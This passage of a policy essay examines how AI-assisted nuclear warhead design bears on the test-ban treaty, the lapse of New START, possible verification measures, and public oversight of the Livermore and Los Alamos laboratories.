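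A rival would probably not attack because of such an error. The rival might never learn of the error, and it could not count on the warheads failing. If 40 warheads survived an attack and a third of them were duds, about 27 would still explode. Allies are harder to satisfy. Boyd quotes a European leader's estimate that a 5% chance of American retaliation is enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans need a 95% chance to feel reassured. The worst effects would therefore probably be among allies and in Washington, where the president would have to decide how far to trust the remaining evidence.

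This complicates the case for taking more risks to gain time. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who also writes in Budil's volume, argues that the weapons programme has worried too much about risks to individual projects and too little about the risk that deterrence fails. Williams says the B61-13 was early partly because managers accepted "heightened programmatic risk". That was reasonable for a bomb so similar to its predecessor. But if a serious error were found in a novel warhead after it entered service, it would damage the deterrence that faster work was meant to strengthen, and the United States would need older warheads to replace it. Faster design could therefore be a reason to keep a larger reserve, at least until the new types have a track record.

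## What AI-assisted design means for the test ban and arms control

A warhead that has never been exploded can have only a partial track record. Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) hoped this would discourage countries from developing new designs. Better simulation weakens that obstacle, and AI may weaken it further.

### What the treaty bans

The CTBT bans only nuclear explosions. According to a commentary on *Article I*, a party must not carry out a nuclear explosion, must prevent nuclear explosions in any place it controls, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The treaty doesn't define "nuclear explosion", but an older National Academies study explains that the negotiators meant any nuclear yield above zero. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) places the line in practice at a self-sustaining, supercritical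 chain reaction. Subcritical experiments stay below that line, and a computer releases no nuclear energy. A laboratory can therefore simulate a new warhead, train a surrogate model on old test results or ask an AI agent for better designs without breaking the treaty.

The preamble to the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) is more ambitious, describing a halt to explosions as a way of "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons". India wanted to make this the treaty's principal objective, and Pakistan proposed something similar, according to an Acronym Institute account of the negotiations. India also wanted a review conference after ten years to check progress towards the preamble's aims. Of India's proposals, the negotiators adopted only the review, which is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, and it has not yet done so. It is therefore hard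 to argue that designing a new warhead on a computer is illegal, even if it defeats one of the preamble's aims.

The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States and China among those that have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory. All three countries have declared moratoria on testing.

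Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, at least until they make clear that they will not join. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the CTBT, explaining that it is "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). This statement does not renounce the treaty, so the duty presumably still applies to the United States.

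### The 2025 order to test

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so he may have had delivery systems in mind. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the order meant system tests without nuclear explosions. According to *Pits, NNSA funding, the future of weapons testing* (Salem, 2025), Wright did not think the president meant a "mushroom cloud" in the Nevada desert, but Trump did not settle the matter in a television interview a few days later.

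President Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. China denied having a secret test programme.

In February 2026 US officials accused China of a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, muffled to reduce its seismic signal. They said it caused a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but located them more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it may miss a very small test. Both events were far below that threshold, so the organisation could not say what caused them. An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in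 force.

By early December 2026 the United States had still not carried out an explosive nuclear test. On 30 September NNSA set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). Rusten notes that Russia had questioned similar experiments in 2023 and 2024, so even research on detection can look suspicious to other countries.

### What New START counted

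Strategic arms treaties have limited the number of weapons and launchers, not the design of warheads. The agreements of the 1970s dealt mainly with missile launchers, which satellites could see. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers whether deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the warheads stayed covered, and inspectors learned nothing about their nuclear design. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried.

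New START expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their weapons. A country that replaced 400 old warheads with 400 of a new design would have had the same total as before.

Inspecting design work would be much harder than counting missiles. The same staff can use the same code to simulate an ageing part or a new warhead. Inspectors could tell the two apart only from the input files, which would reveal the designs. They also could not easily count or confiscate the results, since a surrogate model like Livermore's would fit on a phone.

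New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their strategic arsenals for the first time in decades. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty for another year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). When the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

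Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no cuts and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing, but AI was not one of the declaration's four subjects.

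### Simulation as support for the ban, or a way round it

People have disagreed about how simulation affects the test ban ever since the treaty was negotiated. One view is that simulation makes a ban acceptable, because a government will give up testing permanently only if it can trust its old warheads. The politics of the 1990s followed this logic. When President Clinton proposed a zero-yield ban in 1995, he made a strong stewardship programme one of his conditions. Opponents in the Senate doubted that such a new programme would work.

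The record since then favours the supporters. Rusten writes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no need to resume explosive testing. Those officials oversee the programme they are judging, and their detailed reasons are secret, but the laboratory directors have had many chances to ask for a test.

The opposing view is that simulation lets the states with the best computers and the most test data escape the purpose of the ban. India refused to sign the treaty partly because the established nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. In making the US government's case for the treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that ending nuclear explosions would restrain countries that already have nuclear weapons as well as newcomers. But if a laboratory can certify an advanced new type of weapon by computer, that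 restraint fails even when every state obeys Article I.

Both arguments can be right, because a code that predicts how an old part will behave can also predict how a new one will. How much the test ban limits new designs depends on how far designers can move from the old tests before a careful director refuses to certify the result. Kimball (2025) argues in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the taboo on testing still impedes more advanced designs. This has some support, since no US weapon has completed the full development series for new warheads since the Cold War. But there was little demand for new warheads for much of that time, so the taboo isn't the only reason. The W93, now in that series, will give better evidence of whether the taboo still impedes new designs.

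### What learned models change

Learned models speed up design but supply no new nuclear test data, so they do little to expand the range of designs a laboratory can safely certify. But they can search that range far more thoroughly. Suppose only one promising design in 100 is close enough to old tests to be certified. A team that studies 20 designs has an 82% chance of finding none that qualify, while an agent that studies 1,000 should find about ten. AI could therefore make the test ban less effective at limiting new weapon types, even if certification standards stay as strict as they are now.

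AI also makes old test records more valuable, since better searches of the archives could find measurements relevant to a new design. This favours the countries that tested most. The United States has conducted 1,054 tests, China 45 and North Korea six. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that renewed US testing would lead others to test and give them a chance to catch up. Rusten thinks China would probably gain more from new tests than the United States or Russia. If models trained on test data become an important tool, the United States will have another reason to keep the moratorium, since new tests by other countries would erode its lead in data.

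Standards of proof also differ between countries. The United States dropped a simple type of atomic bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the complete weapon. A government that accepts fairly good odds of success could field a more advanced design that an American laboratory director would reject. The ban restrains such a government only if its scientists doubt their predictions, and a surrogate model with unjustifiably narrow error bars could remove that doubt.

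### Designs that create a reason to test

A third possibility is that AI creates pressure to end the testing moratorium, rather than supporting the ban or providing a quiet way around it. The table compares a refurbished warhead with a novel design from an automated search. Its numbers are invented, on the assumption that a successful test would reduce the uncertainty to 15 in both cases.

| Design | Margin | Uncertainty now | Ratio now | Ratio after a test |
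|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refurbished | 30 | 17 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| Novel | 45 | 50 | 0.90 | 3.0 |

A test would add little to the case for the refurbished warhead, which already passes. The novel design looks better on paper, but nobody could responsibly certify it without a test. If the military had come to depend on it and NNSA had spent billions, the laboratory director would have a strong reason to ask for a test. One test would not show how much performance varies between devices, so the director might want several.

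The directors could officially express this pressure to test in their annual letters, which cover useful tests as well as necessary ones. Congress can refuse to authorise a new weapon, but the statutory ban on testing appears to have lapsed, so a president could resume testing by changing policy, provided the funding was available. The United States, Russia and China all keep programmes that would allow them to test again.

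The consequences would extend beyond the first test. Lederer (2026), in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, warned of a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped". The risk of a first test seems low while designers stay close to tested warheads. It would grow if NNSA committed to the tailored weapons it wants for deterrence before anyone had checked how far they depart from tested designs. The easiest safeguard is to check this at the feasibility stage, when the laboratory can still drop a design without much loss.

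### Who can check the laboratories at home

Foreign inspectors can't see design work, so scrutiny inside the United States matters more. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group based near Livermore, argues that AI could speed up weapons work while public oversight stays slow and limited. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL* makes the same criticism. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, about 89% of Livermore's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. The group also says that even the lab's basic science projects may strengthen the staff, facilities and models that weapons work uses.

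The group's most concrete worry is safety at the sites. An AI summary that leaves out a hazard could lead managers to approve a job without the right protective equipment. Faster planning could also push a facility to run more experiments than its maintenance and waste handling can support. The group wants independent validation, records of uncertainty, rules on when staff may not use AI, and someone to hold accountable if an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. It also asks how much electricity and water the new computing will need. It fears that outsiders will have fewer documents to examine as more work moves into classified data and companies' software.

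Officials have answered only part of this. Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges that the Department of Energy and Livermore accept the need for human oversight and careful validation. Williams writes that AI can support but never replace the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers, and that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. These assurances cover launch decisions and responsibility, but neighbours and Congress can't learn from them which safety documents AI helped to write. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department did not reply when Scientific American asked them for comment on Genesis. The request for specific rules is reasonable, because seven of the programme's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, and one of them involves using AI in safety planning to remove "red tape".

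### What arms control could still verify

Openness at test sites is the most practical measure. Rusten proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on standard equipment to measure neutrons during experiments with plutonium or uranium. The readings could show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The head of NNSA publicly suggested this approach in 2023, and US laboratories have studied methods for the underground site in Nevada where they conduct subcritical experiments. These measurements would help to close the monitoring gap below 500 tonnes, but only at sites that a country opened to them. They could not reveal whether an experiment was meant to study ageing or a new design.

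The United States and China have at least discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China first raised the idea and that the talks covered Department of Energy laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) reports that the discussions were informal and took place mostly around meetings of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) reports that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that Trump and Xi did not take up the idea when they met in September. Visitors could see tunnels, equipment and building work, but they would learn almost nothing about the calculations.

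Talks between laboratories could reduce misunderstandings that visits can't. Rusten wants experts to explain to each other how their countries interpret a zero-yield moratorium. The experts could also compare standards for validating learned models, without exchanging the models, so that no country relies on a model that its rivals' scientists would consider unsafe. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. However, talks alone can't verify anything, and each laboratory would have to avoid teaching the others how to build better weapons.

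Governments could also declare new designs, for example when a warhead enters development engineering. They would first have to agree on what "new" means. US law offers a starting point because it defines a new weapon by its main nuclear components, not by the method used to design it. Rivals could compare a declaration with budgets, factory activity and missile tests, but a country could still leave out a secret programme. The United States would give up less secrecy than its rivals, since it already publishes the names and schedules of its main warhead programmes.

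Checking such a declaration would require measuring real warheads. Researchers have developed instruments that compare a warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead and display only whether they match. In principle, inspectors could use these instruments to confirm that a weapon belongs to a declared type without learning its design. They would need to be confident that the reference warhead was genuine. No treaty has yet relied on this method.

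Limits on publishing would address the spread of methods to other countries. They would most naturally apply to weapons-related data, codes and trained models, which governments already have the power to keep secret. A broader ban on publishing laser-fusion methods would do more harm. Outsiders could find the weaknesses in Livermore's and Los Alamos's design agents only because the laboratories published details, and countries with their own large lasers could probably rediscover much of the work. Journals and laboratories can check what authors make public, but not what a state does in secret or steals. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher, told Scientific American that the department should spend some of Genesis's resources on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity may do more than a publication rule to protect a trained model small enough to fit on a phone.

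A limit on warhead production would apply no matter how the warheads were designed. If inspectors could count the plutonium pits leaving a plant, a faster search for new designs would not by itself produce a larger arsenal. The limit would not cover weapons that reuse old pits, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept one soon. But pit plants are large, take years to build and are visible to satellites.
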